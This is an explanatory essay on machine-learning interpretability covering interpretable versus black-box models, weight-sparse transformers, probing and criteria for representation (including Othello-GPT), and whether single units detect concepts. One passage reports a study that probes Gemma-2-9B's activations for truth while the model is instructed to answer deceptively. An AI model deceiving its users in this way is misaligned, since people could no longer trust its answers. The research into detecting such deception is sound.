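COMPAS is a weak example of what deep networks can do because, as Rudin says, experts designed it by hand, and it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO is more relevant. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a model that adds up separate contributions from the input variables. It won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes.

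Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Accuracy improved far more when the team read the models, noticed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and tried again. The most accurate models the team found were simple ones. Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis treats the data as fixed, so it leaves out this benefit of being able to read the models.

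### Comparisons on real tasks

These are Rudin's own projects, and someone who has spent a career building interpretable models is likely to be good at it. Independent comparisons give a more mixed picture. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe one from 2011, in which Johansson and colleagues set opaque models against decision trees and rule lists on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks. The best opaque method was the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its average lead over the best transparent method, a rule-learning algorithm called Chipper, was less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

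Johansson and colleagues' result supports a modest trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Whether the loss of accuracy is "limited", as Garouani and colleagues call it, depends on the use. A fall from 85% to 80% accuracy would mean a third more errors, which a company screening compounds might accept but a patient might not.

All this assumes that people understand the models called interpretable. In 2022, Andrew Bell and colleagues tested that assumption on public-policy problems. They measured a model's explainability by whether people could anticipate its output and identify the most important input variables, and by asking people how well they thought they understood it. According to Garouani and colleagues, Bell's team found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Bell's team also found that the supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to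 explain than the black boxes, and that giving people more information about a model did not necessarily help.

If a model's type does not determine how well people understand it, the horizontal axis of DARPA's chart is in the wrong order, and Rudin's remedy loses some of its appeal. People misread even linear models, which only multiply each input variable by a weight and add up the results. Rudin can reply that a short rule list shows a trained auditor exactly what the model computes, even if lay readers misunderstand it, and that tests of lay understanding do not measure this benefit.

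Garouani and colleagues' experiments fit the theory about small samples. They built logical rules into a small neural network that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When they trained it on 70% of the data, correct rules raised accuracy only from 85.52% to 85.85%. With 30%, the gain was larger, from 83.62% to 85.07%. Wrong rules lowered accuracy to 84.13% even with plenty of data. The network with rules is still a neural network, so these results show when a constraint helps accuracy but provide little evidence about readability.

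### Pixels and words

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tabular data, where each column already means something to people. "Prior offences" is a useful input variable because somebody decided what counts as an offence and counted them. A model only has to combine a few such columns, and a short rule can do that.

A pixel has no such meaning. Its brightness is almost no evidence of whether a photograph shows a sparrow, and moving the sparrow slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels. Rudin accepts that a short rule about pixels makes no sense and that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy on images. A model first has to detect features such as beaks and feathers from the pixels, and a network learns to do this in the layers that are hard to interpret. What a word such as "bank" contributes to a text also depends on the words around it, even though words seem more like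 columns in a table than pixels do.

The statistical argument for simple models is also weaker here. An expert can usually name the species in a photograph of a bird, so the task lacks the kind of noise found in predicting future arrests. Dziugaite and colleagues note that when a large set of models contains a nearly perfect one, the set's estimation error may shrink like C/m instead of √(C/m), where C is the richness of the set and m is the number of examples. If C is 100 and m is 10,000, the error is 0.01 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants. The unrestricted set then needs much less data to outperform the restricted one.

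For images, Rudin proposes a network with an extra layer of prototypes, which are parts of training pictures that the network selects as typical of a class. The network compares patches of a new photograph with these prototypes, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adds up the weighted similarities to classify the photograph. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the comparison is part of the computation. But ordinary deep layers still produce the descriptions being compared, so a person can see that the network matched two throats without knowing what made them similar.

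### The price for language models

OpenAI researchers have measured this trade-off directly in language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights after every training step and setting most of them to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections for a person to trace.

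They then set 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could perform the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss on the training task.

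The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark. In another task, the network estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close too few brackets. The network made this error, as did dense models of similar ability.

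In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger network could regain the lost accuracy, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the level of leading models.

Even with that trade-off, much of the network remains unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted single weights from one of these models and had a language model write a short rule for where each deletion would affect the predictions. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25%. On fresh text,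 15% of the nonzero weights reliably had a passing rule. The figure was 9.6% for another sparse model, 1.5% for that model's dense counterpart and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a small dense model. A passing rule describes when a weight matters, but not necessarily what it does.

Limiting the number of active units instead of the number of weights may be cheaper. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 five-layer models on children's stories, varying the width of the layers and how many units could be active at once. Their results roughly follow

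$$L = 1.696 \, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where L is the loss, M the width as a multiple of 256 units, and K the number of units active for each token. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide brings it back down.

The readability test had a language model describe a unit from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for a model with eight active units per layer, and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss. The sparse model needed layers eight times as wide to match the dense model's loss. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for models that do more than generate children's stories.

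The largest attempt so far has a more modest goal. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Just before the output, a layer splits the model's internal state into concepts with human labels, concepts the model learned on its own, and a remainder. The final step only multiplies and adds, so the score of each possible token is the exact sum of contributions from these three parts. Guide Labs reports results within about 10% of those of comparable models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

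That is a far smaller penalty than Gao and colleagues found, but the model is interpretable in a different way. A reader can see which concepts raised a word's score, but the layers that decide which concepts are present are still an ordinary transformer. Guide Labs also measures how much of each prediction passes through the concept layer, counting both labelled and unlabelled concepts. A model could therefore score close to 100% even if most of its output came from concepts nobody has named.

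## When a network can be said to represent something

Labelling part of a network with a human concept, as Guide Labs does in Steerling, implies that the part represents that concept. Researchers usually defend such claims by training a probe, a small model that reads a property off another network's activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) gives the strong form of the assumption behind this practice: a network represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict the property from its activations. The argument from a successful probe goes like this:

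1. A probe predicts the property from the activations, even on new inputs.
2. Therefore the activations carry information about the property.
3. Therefore the network represents the property.

In an influential early use of probes, researchers studied BERT, a language model from 2018. Surface properties of words were easiest to read from its early layers, grammar from later layers, and meaning from layers later still. Researchers inferred that BERT processes a sentence in the same order as traditional language software, although the probes had shown only where each property was easy to read.

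The field's vocabulary makes the step to "represents" look trivial. Machine-learning researchers call any vector of activations a representation, so every network has plenty of them. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word to explain behaviour, and mean that the system would have failed at its task if it had not represented the property. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that many explanations of language models presuppose this stronger sense, and proposes three criteria for it:

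- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a particular input.

Philosophers disagree about the details, so Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a definition. Harding tests for information by training a probe, but activations can correlate with a property that a given probe fails to decode, so it helps to treat correlation and decodability as separate criteria.

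### Correlation and decoding

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree does nothing with it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example to separate information from representation, and adds that a system can share a great deal of information with its surroundings without any of its states representing them. Information of this kind is especially easy to find in a deep network. The pixels of a photograph already determine whether it shows a cat, and much of the information in them survives into the first layers of any network, trained or not.

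Decoding asks for more. To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on inputs with known labels, such as sentences in which someone has marked every noun and verb, and saves the activation vector h from one layer for each word. The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe multiplies h by a table of weights W to get one score per label, then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh)$$

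Training adjusts W to lower the loss on some of the examples, and the researcher tests the probe on the rest. A nonlinear probe adds a layer of units between its input and output, which makes it a small neural network.

A successful probe does prove that the information is there. If Z is the property, H(Z) the uncertainty about it beforehand and H(Z | h) the uncertainty left once h is known, then

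$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \ge H(Z) - \text{expected loss of the probe}$$

With four equally common labels, H(Z) is 1.39 nats, which is the loss from guessing. If a probe reaches a loss of 0.39 on fresh examples, the activations carry at least 1.00 nat of information about the label. This is only a lower bound, so a probe may fail because it is the wrong probe, even when the information is present. The "only if" half of the popular assumption is therefore false as well.

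### How much of the work the probe does

The inequality does not account for how difficult the information was for the probe to extract. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. When the probe labels "walk" as a verb, it may have identified the word from the activations and applied a label it memorised during its own training.

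Their control task measures this. They took the 45 grammatical tags used in a standard collection of English text and gave every word in the vocabulary one at random, so that "walk" might be an adverb wherever it appears. Knowledge of grammar is useless here, and a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the random one selectivity. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

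| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% score is weak evidence of how ELMo encodes grammar. A paper reporting only the first column would make the three probes look equally good. Dropout, the usual way of constraining probes, did not reliably help.

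Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. Earlier studies had found the first layer slightly better for grammatical tags, and the linear probe was also more accurate on that layer, at 97.2% against 96.6%. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. Even with an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, a probe reached 96.3% accuracy.

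*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for always giving a word the same tag, which removes the ambiguity of real language and makes the task artificial and rather easy. The paper also disputes what probes are for, arguing that if the question is only how much information the activations hold, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. That is correct, but activations nearly always hold a lot of information, so measuring the amount reveals little.

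*Probing via Prompting* (2022) undermines Hewitt and Liang's assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. The same probes were substantially less accurate on random tags when used on a network with random weights instead of a trained one, so their accuracy depends on the network too. The selectivity measure also ranked the paper's own probe as the least selective, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

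*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative, which scores a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in batches and retrains the probe after each. The later batches take fewer bits if the probe learns the pattern from a few examples than if it has to memorise the vocabulary. The score therefore reflects how easily the probe learned, which accuracy alone does not measure.

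Control tasks are still used. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains them and takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property. Even where that is true, it concerns only what a probe can extract from the network.

### Whether the network uses it

*Use and usability* (2026), which compares notions of representation across four disciplines, illustrates the gap with an example from the brain. A brain area may hold information in a convenient format, but if nothing passes that information to the rest of the system, it plays no part in producing or explaining the organism's behaviour.

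In Harding's test for use, researchers alter the activations so that they carry less information about the property, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention removes the information that the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model switches to "was" instead, that is no evidence that it was using the subject's number.

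Both halves of the test are hard to carry out. Nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so Harding recommends training several plausible probes and checking that the intervention makes all of them less certain. Researchers should also train probes for other properties and check that their readings stay the same. A popular technique, iterative null space projection, falls short on both counts. It finds the directions that linear probes rely on and deletes them one after another. A nonlinear probe may still recover the property afterwards, and the deletion can destroy other information that shares those directions.

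Recent experiments show that the features a probe reads can differ greatly from those that affect a network's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from 2024, when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of items from a large learned dictionary. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

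When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that appeared high in both rankings, between 13% and 27% of the model's answers flipped, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The contrast shrank when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. There, the figures were 12% for features high in both rankings, 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1% for random ones. So the probe-only features did affect the model's answers, but much less than their weight in the probe would suggest. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a clearer difference in the small model Llama-3.2-1B, where removing features that contributed only to the probe's reading flipped no outputs for any of four concepts.

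### Whether it can be wrong

Harding's third criterion requires that the system itself can be mistaken. If a tree fails to grow a ring in a drought year, a forester who counts the rings may get its age wrong, but that mistake is the forester's, not the tree's.

In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, while keeping their other outputs steady. If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, its earlier state misrepresented the word; otherwise, the error came from somewhere else. A network with no information about parts of speech would also fail on this sentence, but it would not be misrepresenting anything.

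Calling a state wrong requires some standard of what it is for. *Use and usability* describes a system that responds to a face-like object as if it were a face. This is an error only if we assume the system's job is to find faces rather than face-like things in general. Harding supplies the standard by tying representation to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same information condition as Harding and closely related conditions on use, but argues that a general theory should not depend on a task in this way. It also drops misrepresentation from the list of conditions, arguing that representing or misrepresenting something does not by itself explain why a system succeeds or fails.

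That objection seems right about explanation, since a correct internal state doesn't help explain the output if later layers don't use it. But the possibility of error is still useful as a test, because researchers can make a state conflict with the input and see which of the two the output follows.

### A network that keeps track of a board

Researchers ran this test on a small network that plays Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colour of many discs, some of which have changed several times.

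In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves, such as "D6, C4", from 20 million games of random legal play. The model never received the board or the rules, and its only task was to predict the next move. On games outside its training data, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

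They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The linear probes' error rates never fell below 20%, hardly better than the roughly 27% they got on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes were wrong on just 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the random network. Since the same kind of probe failed on the random network, the low error rate could not have come from the probe alone.

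To test for use, Li and colleagues edited the board. They took the activations x partway through a game, picked a square and changed x step by step until the probe reported the other colour there:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

This is the same procedure that trains a network, except that it adjusts the activations instead of the weights. L is the gap between the probe's reading and the desired board, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because information from before the edit would otherwise return. They then took the network's top N moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

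Without an edit, the choices contained an average of 2.68 such errors because they suited the old board. The edit reduced the average to 0.12. Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and which therefore could not have appeared in training. On these boards, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's encoding of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". Within a year, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the probes had been trained on the wrong labels. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and the same rule applies to each if squares are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. With these labels a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the best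 linear probe for black and white.

Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × t is +1. A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum of m and t, so it cannot compute this product.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations at every layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with an average of 0.02 errors. Their discovery corrected a conclusion about the network that had resulted from the researchers' choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

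Othello-GPT, as the network is known, clearly meets the conditions of correlation and decoding. That alone would prove little, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds even on a version with a single layer. The evidence that the network uses the information is much stronger. Neither editing experiment checked that every other property stayed the same, as Harding's ideal test requires, so the edits may have disturbed more than the chosen square. But accidental damage is very unlikely to produce a set of moves that almost exactly matches the legal ones for a board that could never occur.

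The network does not depend on its representation of the board alone. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. A simpler rule may be enough when few empty squares remain and most of them are legal moves. Editing the board representation still worked in this phase, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without editing, so the network probably combines several methods.

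Every successful edit creates an error. The moves so far imply that a disc is white, but the altered state indicates black, and the network chooses its move as if the disc were black. That satisfies Harding's criterion, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle. Natural errors are harder to find in a network that makes one illegal move in 10,000. The copy that Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 human championship games would be a better place to look, since 5.17% of its top choices are illegal. If correcting a wrongly decoded square turned an illegal choice into a legal one, the case would be comparable to the waltzes.

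*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It reports up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board state without labelled examples, and strong similarities between the features that different models learned. This makes it unlikely that the original result was a quirk of one network, but being able to decode the board state accurately is not evidence that the models use it. Othello is also a tiny, fully specified world, and other tests have found networks with incoherent models of larger worlds.

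### What philosophers make of it

Othello-GPT fits well with theories that tie representation to function. Shea, a leading defender of this approach, looks for internal states that interact to carry out a task and whose relation to the world the system can exploit for that task. The relation may be a correlation, as between Othello-GPT's internal states and the squares of the board, or a structural correspondence, as when distances on a map match distances on the ground. Shea holds that a system can acquire a task through learning, and training gave Othello-GPT the task of predicting legal moves.

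Theories based on structure have a problem similar to the one with probes, because researchers can find resemblances between the arrangement of a network's activations and almost anything. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, answers that a structure represents something only if the network's computations exploit it. In transformers, attention exploits structure by comparing pairs of vectors, which makes the relations between them available to later steps. Mallory also expects a single model to represent things in several formats, which would mean that no one kind of probe can find every representation.

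The same requirement has shaped research on whether language models have beliefs. Some researchers trained probes to detect whether a statement is true and described the results as the model's own belief. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that the probes generalised poorly, and that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour suited to its content. Marks and Tegmark then built better datasets and added interventions. In 2025, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for belief that a model can satisfy to varying degrees. A graded standard is more useful than a yes or no for a case like Gemma's, where some features behind a truth probe strongly affect the answers and others barely do.

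Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, thinks that the usual vocabulary is too strong. Duede grants that networks have representations in the functional sense but calls this trivial. The paper is about the sense in which a scientific model represents its target, as a scale model represents a bridge. In a fine-grained model, most parts correspond to something in the target, while a highly idealised model may reproduce the target's overall behaviour with parts that correspond to nothing in it. According to Duede, scientists have no good reason to believe that deep networks in general are fine-grained.

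Duede's main example is a network that predicts a property of chemical compounds. Its developers saw that early layers grouped the elements much as the periodic table does and that later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that their conclusion assumes what it should prove. Each layer transforms the previous layer's numbers, but successive transformations need not correspond to increasingly abstract concepts, even if people call both "levels".

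The warning is fair, and it applies to any study that stops at a suggestive pattern. But Duede goes too far in saying that opacity makes it impossible to evaluate directly how a network's parts relate to its target. The Othello researchers made that evaluation square by square. Their result also weakens Duede's argument that if every unit helps to represent everything, no separate contents can be found. The direction for a single square is spread over as many as 512 numbers, yet when Nanda and colleagues changed the network's representation of that square, the network produced the right moves. This supports a fine-grained reading of one small network and is compatible with Duede's claim that nobody should assume such a reading for all networks.

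Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate text, which its makers define through their choices, rather than directly representing the world or the structure of a language. The claim is about the model as a whole, so some of its internal states could still represent cities or board squares in the functional sense.

In *An Alternative to Cognitivism* (2023), Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito reject the idea that networks encode representations of external things. They trace it to a theory that the brain works with internal symbols for the objects that science describes. They would rather describe a network's mechanisms with the help of phenomenology, the philosophical study of first-person experience. Someone who shares their outlook can accept every measurement on Othello-GPT and say that the edits merely pushed the network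 from one pattern of activity into another. That description is true but doesn't predict which moves will follow an edit. Researchers who took the activations to represent a board could list those moves beforehand.

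## Whether single neurons stand for human concepts

Othello-GPT encodes each square of the board as a direction that can involve hundreds of units, so nobody could find the board by looking at one unit at a time. The belief that every concept has its own unit is the fifth misconception on Freiesleben and König's list.

The idea that a single neuron can stand for a concept is older than deep learning. Neuroscientists use the name "grandmother cell" for a neuron that responds only to one particular person or thing, such as your grandmother. Recordings from single neurons gave the idea some support by showing that cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to simple stimuli and cells in later areas respond to complex ones. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, note that researchers still disagree about whether any cell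 encodes a whole object.

Some small artificial networks contain grandmother cells. Jeffrey Bowers, one of Gale's co-authors, had earlier trained networks to recall lists of words. One unit's activation was higher for every word containing the letter "j" than for any word without it. Such units appeared only when a network had to hold several words in memory at once. Bowers attributes this to the fact that overlapping patterns for several words would blend into an ambiguous mixture, a problem that doesn't arise in a network that classifies one photograph at a time.

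### Labelling units in image networks

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, made an influential case that single units in image networks can stand for human concepts. They studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The training labels named the scenes but not the objects in them, such as beds and paintings.

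In one study, researchers collected the 60 images that activated each unit most and picked out the regions that caused the activation. Paid workers then named what the 60 regions had in common and marked any that didn't fit. A unit's precision was the share that fitted. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Early layers had more units that responded to colours and simple elements, and later layers had more that responded to objects and scenes.

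Zhou and colleagues also repeatedly removed the parts of photographs that mattered least to the correct answer, to find the minimum the network needed to recognise the scene. The bed remained in 87% of bedroom photographs, and paintings remained in 81% of art gallery photographs. So the network relied on beds, but this experiment cannot show whether it detected them with one unit or with a pattern across many.

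In 2017 David Bau and colleagues automated the labelling with a method called Network Dissection. It uses 60,000 images in which every pixel carries labels for the concepts present there, from a list of more than a thousand. The program marks where a filter is strongly active and compares that region with the region labelled, for instance, "bus":

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both regions}}{\text{pixels in at least one region}}$$

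A filter counts as a bus detector if the overlap between the filter's region and the bus, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low. If each covers 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, because 8/192 is about 0.042.

Researchers also label units by generating pictures. They adjust an image x step by step to raise the unit's activation a(x) as far as possible:

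$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, a(x)$$

Adjusting pixels freely often produces patterns that look like noise. Newer versions therefore search only among the outputs of a second network trained to produce realistic images. One image generated this way for a filter in AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, looks like a lighthouse. Some of the resemblance may come from the second network's training rather than from the filter.

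Freiesleben and König distrust these images because the result depends heavily on the search's starting image. A picture with wing-like shapes may also contain small patterns that people overlook but the unit responds to.

Gale and colleagues tested how often people can name what such pictures show. They showed volunteers 3,299 panels of 100 generated images each, one panel per AlexNet unit, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. In the output layer, where training ties each unit to a category, at least 80% of viewers said yes for 59% of the panels. In the two hidden layers they tested, at least 80% said yes for only 4% and 3% of the panels. Even for those panels, what people named matched the category of the photograph that activated the unit most strongly in just 34% and 23% of cases.

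### Three reasons for doubt

Labelling units with human concepts makes sense if networks learn those concepts. Freiesleben and König say that much of their field assumes they do, on the grounds that a complex task cannot be solved any other way. They give three reasons for thinking otherwise.

Developers often train networks with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. A network that relied on a single unit to detect wings would fail whenever that unit was off, so training pushes it to spread the information across units. This counts against having exactly one unit per concept, but a network with ten wing units would still work under dropout. Network Dissection found such duplication when it labelled 25 filters in a single layer of the image network GoogLeNet as bus detectors.

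Freiesleben and König also point out that removing the "wing" unit from a bird classifier barely changes how well it classifies birds with different wings. They doubt that such a unit represents wings, which fits the condition that a state counts as a representation only if the network uses it. But if the network has ten wing units, removing one should make little difference, and the informative experiment is to remove all ten.

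The published evidence on removing units is mixed. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues found that highly selective units were not especially important to a network's performance. The same year, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the units most selective for a category tended to reduce accuracy on that category more than on others. Both findings can be right, because completely losing one of 1,000 equally common categories lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

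Their last reason is that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate and cope with many different tasks, and image classifiers do neither. But a concept can be useful even to a system that doesn't communicate. Bedrooms usually contain beds, so a network that recognises scenes does better if it can detect beds. The argument is weakest for language models, which learn from text that people wrote to communicate and use the same weights for a wide range of tasks.

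Some units may still stand for human concepts. Whether a unit's label is justified depends on how reliably the unit responds to the labelled concept, and Freiesleben and König remark in passing that the match between units and concepts is much less impressive than people assume.

### The monarch butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues had measured how good the match is. They ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million photographs, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of more than 5,000 units in its last three hidden layers. Besides precision, they used measures from signal detection. To apply these, a researcher chooses a threshold and treats every activation above it as a detection:

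$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{monarchs above threshold}}{\text{all images above threshold}} \qquad \text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{monarchs above threshold}}{\text{all monarchs}}$$

Unit 1199 in the layer called fc6 looks like a detector of monarch butterflies. Its precision is far above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required, but the other figures are much less flattering:

| Question about unit 1199 | Answer |
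|---|---|
| How many of its 60 strongest images show monarchs? | 59 of 60 (98%) |
| How many of all the monarch images are among those 60? | 59 of 1,241 (5%) |
| How many monarch images leave its activation at zero? | 72 of 1,241 (6%) |
| Above the threshold that best separates monarchs from other images, how many images show something else? | More than 99% |

The unit passes the first test because that test measures precision over only 60 images and leaves out the other 700,000. A strict threshold excludes nearly all the monarchs, while a lenient one accepts a great many other things.

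Two of these figures make the unit look worse than it is. No unit could have a hit rate above 5% on 60 images, because there are 1,241 monarch images. The false-alarm figure reflects how rare monarchs are, at about one image in 580. The lenient threshold is the one that maximises the hit rate plus the share of other images below the threshold, minus one. On this scale 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and the unit scores 0.82. It would get that score if, for example, 92% of monarchs and 10% of other images were above the threshold. That would be about 1,140 monarchs and some 72,000 other images, so most of the images that activate the unit would not be monarchs, even though it separates monarchs from other images fairly well.

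A third measure avoids both problems. Gale and colleagues lowered the threshold until the first image from another category appeared, and measured the share of monarchs found by then. The letter "j" unit would score 100% on the equivalent test. The best hidden unit in their AlexNet sample, another that favours monarchs, scored 8%. They say the term "object detector" implies better performance than that, though they grant that this is a matter of terminology. Unit 1199 probably responds to some pattern that is more common in images of monarchs than in other images.

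Morcos and colleagues had used a different measure of selectivity, which compares the mean activation for one category with the mean for everything else:

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\text{other}}}$$

This score can be even more misleading than precision. One unit scores 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, yet the most common category among the images that activate it most strongly is orangutans. When a unit's activation is zero for most images, a few high activations are enough to produce a high score.

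Gale and colleagues also tested the supposed bus detectors on 100,000 images, including 300 bus photographs. The GoogLeNet filter that Network Dissection rated highest for buses was on average about three times as active for buses as for other images, yet none of the 100 images that activated it most had a bus label. In another network, VGG-16, two filters tied for the highest rating, and 45 and 53 of their top 100 images had bus labels. This comparison is a little unfair to Network Dissection, which checks where objects are in a picture, because each ImageNet photograph has only one label. A photograph labelled "traffic light" counts against the filter even if it also shows a bus.

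### Units that respond to what is missing

The images that activate a unit most strongly also leave out whatever suppresses it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, investigated units whose activation rises when a concept is absent. Such a unit needs only a negative weight from a unit that detects, say, a spaniel's snout, and a positive weight from something else, such as a unit that detects a setter's feet. It is then most active for setter feet without a spaniel snout. Images chosen or generated to activate it show the feet but don't show that the snout matters.

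Hesse and colleagues looked for the image patches that lower a unit's activation most. For each unit in the last layer of three image networks, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a suppressing one. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer. Some drop was to be expected from patches selected to lower activation, but random patches had little effect.

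In the examples Hesse and colleagues looked at, units that supported one category were often suppressed by parts of objects from similar categories. For instance, a unit important for Border collies became less active when part of a Leonberger, another dog breed, appeared. They judged these examples by eye, so it is uncertain how many units follow the pattern.

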